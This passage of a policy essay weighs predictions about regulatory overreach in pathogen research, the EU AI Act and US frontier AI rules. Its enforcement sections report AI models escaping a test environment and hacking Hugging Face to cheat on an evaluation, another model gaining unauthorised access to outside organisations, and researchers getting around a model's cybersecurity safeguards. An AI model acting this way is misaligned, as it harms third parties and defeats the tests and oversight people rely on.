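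The pause covered more research than officials had intended. Mice don't naturally catch MERS, for example, so researchers adapt the virus or the mice to test treatments, and adapting a virus to infect mice can count as making it more dangerous. *The New York Times* reported in December 2017, when the government ended the pause, that the order had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had granted exceptions allowing 10 of them to continue, five on influenza and five on MERS.

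The prediction that the pause would stop harmless work therefore came true at first, though officials then corrected the problem for about half the projects. The prediction that restrictions would grow failed for the time being, because the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review by a health department panel. By early 2023 the panel had examined only three projects. A critic of the rule could take this as proof that the review was narrow, while supporters of stricter control thought it showed that NIH was sending the panel too few projects.

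Officials then widened the review in May 2024 with a policy that combined the rules on misusable research with those on dangerous viruses and covered more agents. It was due to start on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy.

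COVID-19 prompted the order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) described the pandemic as probably the result of a laboratory incident. Many scientists think the virus more likely spread to people from animals, and the question is still open. The fact sheet also promised safer research "without impeding U.S. innovation".

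NIH began halting projects that summer. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*, puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on the disease, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards and said an NIH official had listed another 172 awards, on all subjects, for possible suspension. Scientists don't usually regard tuberculosis as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other halted projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and did not use pathogens directly.

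Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under a clause about making a pathogen resistant to treatment. A study of how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to drugs can easily fit that description, although its purpose is to keep the drugs working. The suspensions are the best evidence in the biosafety record for a scope claim, because officials applied a vaguely worded order, written with pandemics in mind, to research on a treatable disease. By September 2026 they had kept the 40 projects suspended for more than a year.

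The replacement came in July 2026, months after the 120-day deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It names seven outcomes of such research, including making a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct one. To count as dangerous, the research must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as a surge in hospital admissions. The policy also bans making mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules.

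The seven outcomes are almost word for word the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. In 2012 agencies used the list to identify which studies to examine, and only if the study used one of 15 agents. In 2026 the list defines which studies they must not fund, for any agent that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things. Schauer described this kind of growth, in which people who inherit a rule use it in a way its writers had not planned. The requirement of serious harm could still keep the ban narrow, but officials will decide how to interpret it.

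The policy also adds duties for research that might fall under the ban:

- The researcher and the university must assess the risks and plan how to avoid the forbidden outcomes.
- A single national review body, separate from the agency that would pay for the work, then recommends whether to fund it, normally within 90 days.
- The review body may check up to a quarter of the cases each year in which researchers have certified that the rules don't apply.
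- A researcher whose work takes an unexpected dangerous turn must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a turn can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That phrase comes from the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses from people who obtain public money with false statements. A university lawyer would have good reason to advise caution, much as the lawyers for Vienna's housing company did over doorbells.

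Scientists have made similar predictions. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. She noted that researchers often do experiments because they can't predict the results.

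Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research, so his doubts about the policy carry more weight. He said the possible ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The policy's text partly supports him. Under a footnote, officials are to weigh the benefits of research that helps to develop medicines, but under a definition elsewhere, a risk-reduction plan is not a way to get dangerous research allowed.

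Agencies must fill in the details, and their deadline is unclear. One part of the document gives them 120 days, which ran out in mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180, which will end in January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the halted projects will stay paused until NIH has set its own requirements. The policy does not apply to privately funded research at institutions that take no federal funds, though officials plan to explore new laws that would cover it.

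NIH is proposing to tighten some ordinary biosafety rules and loosen others. Its draft replacement for the recombinant DNA guidelines would widen their scope, require institutions to get NIH's approval for a written assurance every four years, and make them publish all their accident reports online. But local committees could let one member approve many low-risk experiments, and the rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants, according to NIH's table of changes. NIH describes this as "removing red tape for low-risk research" in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

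### Why some rules loosened

The table compares the main cases on the features that seem most likely to matter.

| Rule | Who wrote it | What prompted it | Evidence about the danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Scientists and their funding agency | Scientists' own worries, with no accident | Quickly reassuring | Mostly relaxed by 1982 |
| German Act, 1990 | Parliament | Lawsuits and public opposition | Reassuring by then | Simplified in 1993 |
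| Select-agent laws, 2001–02 | Congress | Five deaths from anthrax | Confirmed that misuse was possible | Kept, with some agents added and others dropped |
| Funding pause, 2014 | White House | Laboratory accidents | Little new | Replaced by review in 2017 |
| Gain-of-function order and policy, 2025–26 | White House | COVID-19 | Disputed | Too early to know |

Safety evidence seems to matter most, but it is more informative about some dangers than others. If researchers repeat an experiment *n* times without an accident, they can be about 95% confident that the risk each time is below 3/*n*. Three thousand uneventful experiments rule out a risk of one in a thousand, but ruling out a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic would take three million. Asking for that many is reasonable, because if the pandemic would kill ten million people, a one-in-a-million risk still amounts to ten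 deaths per experiment on average. Years without a disaster reassured people about K-12, but the same record would be much weaker evidence that work with an airborne influenza virus is safe.

The form of a restriction affects how fast evidence builds up. The 1976 guidelines let most work continue in secure laboratories, so NIH could feed its altered bacteria to mice. A funding ban stops federally supported researchers from doing such work, so if the 2026 policy is too strict, they won't be able to do the experiments that might show it.

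A scare in the news made tighter rules more likely, although the 2014 pause, which followed a scare, was later lifted. It also matters who gains from the research. By 1980 companies were forming around recombinant DNA, just as software firms backed the campaign to loosen encryption rules. Gain-of-function research on viruses has no such industry behind it, and its main defenders are scientists who depend on government grants.

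The effect of who writes a rule is harder to assess. The people at NIH who wrote the guidelines knew enough to see when the rules had become excessive, and they met the scientists who wanted changes. Critics of gain-of-function research see this closeness as a fault. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, wrote that under the 2026 policy funding agencies would stop grading their own homework. Walters thought the old arrangement had worked reasonably well, but also saw good theoretical reasons to separate funding from oversight. An independent board might catch risks that NIH missed, but it might also have less reason to notice when a restriction has stopped being useful.

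Five cases are far too few to separate these causes, especially since the NIH guidelines had nearly all the favourable conditions at once. The German Act shows that restrictions set by law can loosen, since a parliament wrote it amid angry public opposition and still simplified it within four years. Executive policies are not always easy to reverse in the direction scientists want. The White House could end the 2014 pause without Congress, but it could also replace the 2024 policy the day before it took effect.

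### Scores

| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulating unmeasured risks might bring police into the laboratory (Watson and Lederberg, 1975) | Did not come true | NIH enforced its guidelines through grants; the FBI investigated Butler over a known killer, under other laws |
| Some federal law on recombinant DNA was inevitable (Handler, 1977) | Did not come true | No bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate |
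| Each step of federal control would make the next easier (Handler, 1977) | Cannot be tested | Congress never took the first step |
| Scientists' pleas would have little influence on politicians (Reason, 1977) | Did not come true | The bills failed, though perhaps for other reasons |
| Local control would bring a variety of rules (Singer and Lederberg, 1977) | Came true on a small scale | Several states and towns acted, but Cambridge's rules were only slightly stricter than NIH's |
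| Select-agent rules would drive researchers away (microbiologists, after 2001) | Did not come true overall | Papers and authors increased, at a much higher cost per paper |
| The 2025 order would not impede innovation (White House, 2025) | Did not come true | NIH halted 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis |
| The 2026 policy will impede the response to outbreaks (American Society for Microbiology, 2026) | Cannot be tested | Agencies are still working out how to apply it |
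| The 2026 policy will chill all infectious disease research (Gronvall, 2026) | Cannot be tested | Counts of grant applications and papers over several years could settle it |

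## The EU AI Act and whether wide wording means wide application

In July 2026 an amendment to the EU's AI Act took machinery out of the high-risk group, banned a new kind of app, and postponed the duties on high-risk systems six days before most of those duties were due to start. Because of the delay, there is little enforcement to compare with predictions about how officials would apply the Act. But many of the warnings rested on the wording of the 2021 draft, which can be compared with the present law.

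### What the Act regulates

The Act sorts AI mainly by its use. It bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminate copying of pictures from the internet to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses include marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring borrowers. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, keep records, let a person oversee the system and assess it against the rules before selling it. Some other uses only require disclosure, such as telling people that a chatbot is a machine.

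General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, which were not in the 2021 draft. Their makers must document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations normally counts as posing "systemic risk". Makers of such models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

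The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for most other breaches it is €15 million or 3% (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The top rate rose during the negotiations from €30 million or 6% in the 2021 draft, according to Tech Monitor.

### Five ordinary programs

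The school's Excel macro was one of five simple tools that Barczentewicz and Mueller expected the draft to make high-risk. The final definition of an AI system, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, depends on whether the system infers how to generate its outputs. The table applies this definition to all five tools, although no regulator has ruled on any of them.

| Program in the 2021 paper | Likely position now |
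|---|---|
| Excel macro that checks a school's catchment area | Outside the definition, because people wrote the rule it follows |
| Recruitment website that warns applicants who lack a required licence | Outside, for the same reason |
| Bank tool that helps call-centre staff find a customer's files | Outside if it only searches records; if it is AI, probably not high-risk, because it doesn't judge anyone's creditworthiness |
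| Government chatbot that follows a fixed decision tree | Outside if people wrote the tree |
| Road-pricing system that reads number plates and adjusts traffic lights | Partly AI, since software usually learns to read plates from examples; possibly high-risk if faulty lights would endanger people |

Critics still warned that the Act was too broad after legislators began to narrow it. In February 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, said the current version still covered linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and statistical programs used in spreadsheets. Its parent organisation, ITIF (2023), quoted it as predicting "a period of grave AI deterrence in Europe" unless lawmakers fixed this. A year later, when the final definition was known, Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) warned that the definition might still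 cover expert systems, search algorithms and decision trees.

The European Commission answered in guidelines published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July. They exclude ordinary spreadsheets, databases that sort or filter records, sales dashboards and a chess program that uses fixed rules to evaluate positions. But they include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which draw conclusions from knowledge that human specialists encoded. Truth on the Market was therefore right about some expert systems.

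Meeting the Act's definition of AI seldom brings any duties. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The law firm Linklaters criticised the guidelines as opaque but doubted that this mattered much in practice, calling the Act "inch wide; mile deep". It argued that tools sophisticated enough for the heavily regulated uses will usually be AI on any definition. The final Act also exempts most systems on the high-risk list from its duties if they only perform a narrow procedural task or tidy up work that a person has already done. The catchment-area macro would probably qualify for this exemption even if a court decided that it was AI.

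The guidelines may have narrowed the definition too much in one place. They appear to exclude linear and logistic regression, partly because people have used these methods for many years. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list. A bank might therefore avoid the rules by choosing an older method, although the passage is about improving "mathematical optimisation" and may not apply to credit scores. AlgorithmWatch had objected to narrowing the definition because simple software can also seriously harm people. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also complained that the guidelines were unclear.

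The outcome predicted for spreadsheets was averted after the rule was changed, but it is less clear that the critics caused the change. The drafters' stated reasons, in the European Commission's *Recital 12*, are legal certainty, wide acceptance and consistency with the work of international organisations. Of these, only legal certainty was clearly one of the critics' demands.

Barczentewicz and Mueller feared that the ban on "subliminal techniques" could end up covering advertising and social media feeds. Legislators later limited the ban to significant harm and stated in the Act's preamble that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The ban took effect in February 2025, and online advertising has continued in Europe since, so the outcome they feared was also averted after the rule was changed.

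### The code of practice and open models

The Act describes the duties on general-purpose models only briefly, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice with the details. They finished it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

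About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" and would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe.

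Kaplan's complaint about scope had some basis. The Act requires makers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and the code adds that independent outsiders should often take part. But a voluntary code can't extend a company's legal duties, and Meta suffered no penalty for declining to sign. The main consequence of refusing is probably more questions from officials. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, describes the Commission's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". He says officials now expect companies to have signed the code or to be following its three chapters by other means.

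The most alarming predictions about general-purpose models concerned open-source releases, which usually means publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run or modify it. In August 2022 Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warned that a version of the Act favoured by the member states would make open-source developers legally liable and discourage them from releasing models. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, wrote in an open letter that open-source releases in Europe could become impossible if developers had to control how other people used their models.

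The final Act exempts most open-source systems unless they are used for purposes that are banned, high-risk or subject to transparency duties. Makers of open general-purpose models still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, but they can skip most of the documentation. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times that threshold.

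European companies have continued to publish open models. In December 2025, four months after the duties began, Mistral released its largest model yet under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The predicted end of open-source development did not happen, but lawmakers had changed the rule that prompted the prediction. The milder claim that the Act would discourage some releases cannot be tested, because a small developer who quietly decided not to publish a model would leave no trace.

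### Who left Europe, and which products stayed away

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. That June more than 150 executives of European companies warned in an open letter that the Act could drive innovative firms abroad and make investors withdraw. The Center for Data Innovation had already predicted a "brain drain" of AI entrepreneurs.

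OpenAI stayed, opened more European offices and signed the code. No leading American developer has left the EU because of the Act. It is much harder to know whether start-ups have left because of it, since founders also move for money, customers and staff, and nobody keeps a register of their reasons. The high-risk duties, which worried many start-ups most, have not yet taken effect.

Companies did withhold some AI products from Europe, and commentators often blamed the AI Act. In the best-known cases, other laws were responsible or the explanation doesn't fit:

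- Google left the EU out when it expanded its chatbot Bard in May 2023 and launched it there two months later, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its models that handle images as well as text in the EU. Its concern was whether the GDPR allowed it to train them on Europeans' posts.
- Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in June 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. European iPhones got them in April 2025.
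- OpenAI left the EU out when it released a new voice mode for ChatGPT in September 2024. Some people blamed the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition. But OpenAI also left out Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply, and the ban covers only workplaces and schools and had not yet begun.

Italy's temporary order against ChatGPT was also a data protection case. Companies don't always explain delays, so the AI Act may have contributed to some of them, and a company facing several uncertain laws may not know how much each one mattered. But a count of withheld products is mostly evidence about the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act.

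Barczentewicz and Mueller predicted that companies would develop AI elsewhere and enter Europe only once they could afford the extra cost. Europeans waited months for several products, sometimes because of regulation. The prediction therefore partly came true, though not in the way they described.

### The €31 billion

The cost estimate that Barczentewicz and Mueller defended dates from July 2021, when *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. According to Tech Monitor, the €31 billion would be spent by 2025, when the annual cost would exceed €10 billion.

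A study for the European Commission had found that complying with the draft could add 17% to the cost of an AI system. The center seems to have applied that percentage to a high forecast of all AI investment in Europe. Its €31 billion estimate would be 17% of about €180 billion in spending.

The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the Brussels research institute that led that study, objected to this use of it. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS pointed out that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of the total. It was also a maximum, for companies not already doing any of the required work.

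The same calculation on a tenth of the spending gives about €3 billion, before subtracting the cost of work that companies would have done anyway. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the share of systems that are high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 real systems under the draft. It found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were not, and 40% were unclear. If those shares held for spending, the cost would be about €6 billion, or €18 billion if every unclear case were high-risk. CEPS's 10% may have been too low, but even €18 billion is well below €31 billion.

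CEPS also corrected the center's claim that a small business might pay up to €400,000 to comply for one high-risk product. The study's figures were €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The center had apparently added the €330,000 and the €71,400. A company that already had such a system would pay much less, and the same system could be used for later products. In February 2023 ITIF was still reporting that "conformity assessments alone" could cost up to €400,000.

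Neither side was neutral. The center belongs to a think tank that Tech Monitor calls pro-industry, and Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, call it a "high-profile US lobbyist". CEPS did its study for the Commission. But CEPS set out its assumptions and accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge the 10%, whereas the center did not clearly explain its multiplication.

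The argument can't be settled yet, because the estimate covered the years to 2025 and the duties that would cause most of the cost won't start until December 2027. Europe did not spend €31 billion on those duties by 2025, but that is because legislators took longer than the forecast assumed. Like the software industry's forecast of $60 billion in lost encryption sales, this one cannot be tested. The predicted fall in AI investment can't be tested either, because nobody knows how much Europeans would have invested without the Act.

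A fair test could begin in 2028 with what companies actually spend on compliance. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so first-year compliance costs will probably understate the eventual cost.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their makers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier that year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office worked on safety. Such a small staff could not pursue trivial cases, though national authorities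 will do much of the work on high-risk systems.

The Commission had an obvious first case. In July two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received them. Some requests concerned safety, and others copyright and transparency. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that "The AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could order the recall of a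 model in extreme cases. His claim of full enforcement was an exaggeration, since the high-risk duties were still more than a year away.

Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the Commission documents voluntarily, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

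By late November, none of these cases had led to a fine or a recall. Campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders urging the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines if necessary.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act is too narrow. Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption excludes model testing. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development "before they are placed on the market". Whether the Act applies may therefore depend largely on whether the models that escaped were already on the market. The Act's first serious test concerns AI agents that broke into other companies' computers, and the Commission may not have the power to act. The 2021 critics had expected officials to apply the Act to spreadsheets.

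### A ninth ban

Barczentewicz and Mueller predicted that there might be great pressure to use the Act for "any politically salient issues of the day". This prediction has come true twice. Legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while the law was still a draft. In 2026, they used an amendment meant to simplify the Act to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. X's chatbot Grok had caused a scandal around the New Year by doing this to pictures of real people.

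The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the owners of many such sites are hard for regulators to trace and fine.

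Few critics of the Act would defend these apps, so most would probably accept this expansion of the law. The other change that Barczentewicz and Mueller warned about, the Commission moving ordinary sectors into the high-risk group, has not happened. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the amendment added no high-risk uses to the main list and took AI in machinery out of the high-risk rules. Over five years, the Act has therefore expanded its coverage of the most powerful models and the worst uses, and slightly reduced its coverage of less risky ones.

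### Whether the delay proves the critics right

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices and toys. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment gives companies more freedom to use sensitive personal data to detect bias and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

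Opponents of the Act can point out that the EU wrote a law it could not apply on time. The technical standards companies need for compliance were not ready, and politicians justified the amendment as a way to reduce burdens and protect competitiveness, much as critics had demanded in 2021. Companies that prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money early, while those that ignored it lost nothing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain.

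Supporters can reply that the system should correct laws before they do harm, as Hirschman thought it usually did. The EU amended the AI Act within two years, much faster than the United States dropped its encryption controls. According to the law firm commentary in the National Law Review, it is a mistake to regard the amendment as a broad pause. The bans and the rules on general-purpose models still apply.

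The postponement is good evidence that the timetable was unrealistic, which is a fair criticism of the legislators. But it doesn't show whether the high-risk duties are excessive, because officials left most of them unchanged and nobody has had to follow them yet. For the same reason, the delay can't be counted as averting the predicted harm, which may still arrive in December 2027 or may turn out to be small.

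The delay also harms other people. If a faulty system rejects someone's job or loan application in 2027, that person won't have the protections that the Act promised for August 2026. If the EU postpones the duties again as the new date approaches, supporters will find it harder to describe the delays as correction, and critics will have better evidence that the rules don't work.

### Scores

| Prediction | Outcome | Reason |
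|---|---|---|
| The Act would cover spreadsheets and simple statistics (Clifford Chance and others, 2021; ITIF, 2023) | Averted after the rule was changed, provisionally | The final definition and the guidelines leave most of them out; the Court of Justice has not ruled |
| Expert systems, search algorithms and decision trees might be covered (Truth on the Market, 2024) | Came true in part, on paper | Some expert systems are AI under the guidelines, but few of them will have duties |
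| The ban on subliminal techniques could cover advertising (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) | Averted after the rule was changed | The final ban requires significant harm |
| Open-source releases could become impossible (LAION, 2023) | Averted after the rule was changed | The final Act exempts most open models from most duties |
| OpenAI might leave the EU (Altman, 2023) | Did not come true | It stayed and signed the code |
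| Start-ups would move abroad (Center for Data Innovation, 2021; executives' letter, 2023) | Cannot be tested before 2028 | The main duties have not begun, and founders move for many reasons |
| New AI products would reach Europe late (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) | Came true by another route | The delays came mostly from other laws |
| The Act would cost €31 billion by 2025 and cut AI investment by almost 20% (Mueller, 2021) | Cannot be tested | The high-risk duties did not apply in those years |
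| About 10% of systems would be high-risk (CEPS, 2021) | Cannot be tested before December 2027 | Companies have not yet had to classify their systems under the final rules |
| Politicians would use the Act for the issues of the day (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) | Came true | Rules on general-purpose models and the nudification ban |
| Ordinary sectors could move into the high-risk group (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) | Did not come true by the end of 2026 | The 2026 amendment added no high-risk uses and removed machinery |

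## US frontier AI and where overreach came from

The EU wrote a detailed law on AI and has barely begun to enforce it. The United States has no comparable federal law, and its politicians have argued for years about whether one would go too far. Critics of the proposals predicted that programmers would go to jail, companies would stop publishing open models and start-ups would move away. The most drastic action the US government has taken against an AI company instead came under export law, which had also kept Daniel Bernstein from publishing his encryption program in the 1990s. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two newest models worldwide because of an export order.

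### The warnings about SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered only AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, write down how they would prevent that, and be able to shut the model down.

The most alarming warning came in June 2024, when Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, circulated a letter saying that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their models. At the time, the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly lying in a sworn statement, so a developer who honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed it. In August 2024 legislators replaced the criminal penalty with civil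 ones.

Warnings about open models had a firmer basis. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't switch off other people's copies, so the shutdown duty at first seemed to rule out publication. Legislators then limited the duty to copies the developer controls. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care that a model did not lead to catastrophe after other people modified it, unless those people had spent at least $10 million on the changes. Cautious company lawyers might well have advised against publishing.

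The bill would not have covered nearly all start-ups, because few could spend $100 million on a single model. Their complaint was partly about indirect effects, since many of them build products on open models from larger companies. OpenAI warned that engineers might leave California. Wiener replied that moving away would not help, because the bill would apply to any company doing business in the state.

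The wording also made it harder for the bill to cover more models over time. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, points out that a model had to meet both the computing threshold and the $100 million cost threshold while the price of computing kept falling. It cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could not have lowered the $100 million. The biggest companies' budgets were growing, however, so the law would probably still have covered their largest models.

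Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous but would have escaped the bill, which is nearly the opposite of what the start-ups had said. Nobody knows how California's attorney general would have read the bill, so its critics' predictions can't be tested. The American draft on hacking tools never took effect either, but its drafters had listed what they meant to control and later agreed that it was too broad.

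### A federal reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry, to a new use. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

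NetChoice, the trade association that sued over Mississippi's age checks, predicted that the order would keep new companies out of the market and greatly expand federal power over innovation. The Commerce Department could have expanded the order's reach by lowering the threshold without asking Congress, but it never did. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them.

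The Biden administration also wanted cloud companies to find out whether foreign customers were using American data centres to train AI, as ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* reported. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department had finished either rule. The reporting duty did not last long enough to show whether it would have kept anyone out of the market.

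### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers can't punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models or to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

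It is hard to tell how strictly California enforces SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) compares American, European and Chinese rules on AI and lists no case brought under SB 53, though its subject is policy in general.

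Some serious events may fall outside the law. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

The state rules are spreading. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that a similar New York law starts in 2027 and that an Illinois bill passed in May 2026. So a prediction that California's rules would lead to more rules elsewhere looks fairly accurate so far. But SB 53 provides little evidence about whether SB 1047's critics were right, because it leaves out the parts they feared most.

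### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

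Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy reportedly passed their findings to the Treasury Secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

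Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including people in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy of the letter, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The threat of criminal penalties is the closest any of these episodes came to the jail warnings of 2024, and it was aimed at a company worth more than $900 billion.

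The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. The American newspapers that blocked European readers in 2018 could have turned off their tracking instead, but Anthropic had no such easy alternative, at least in the first few days.

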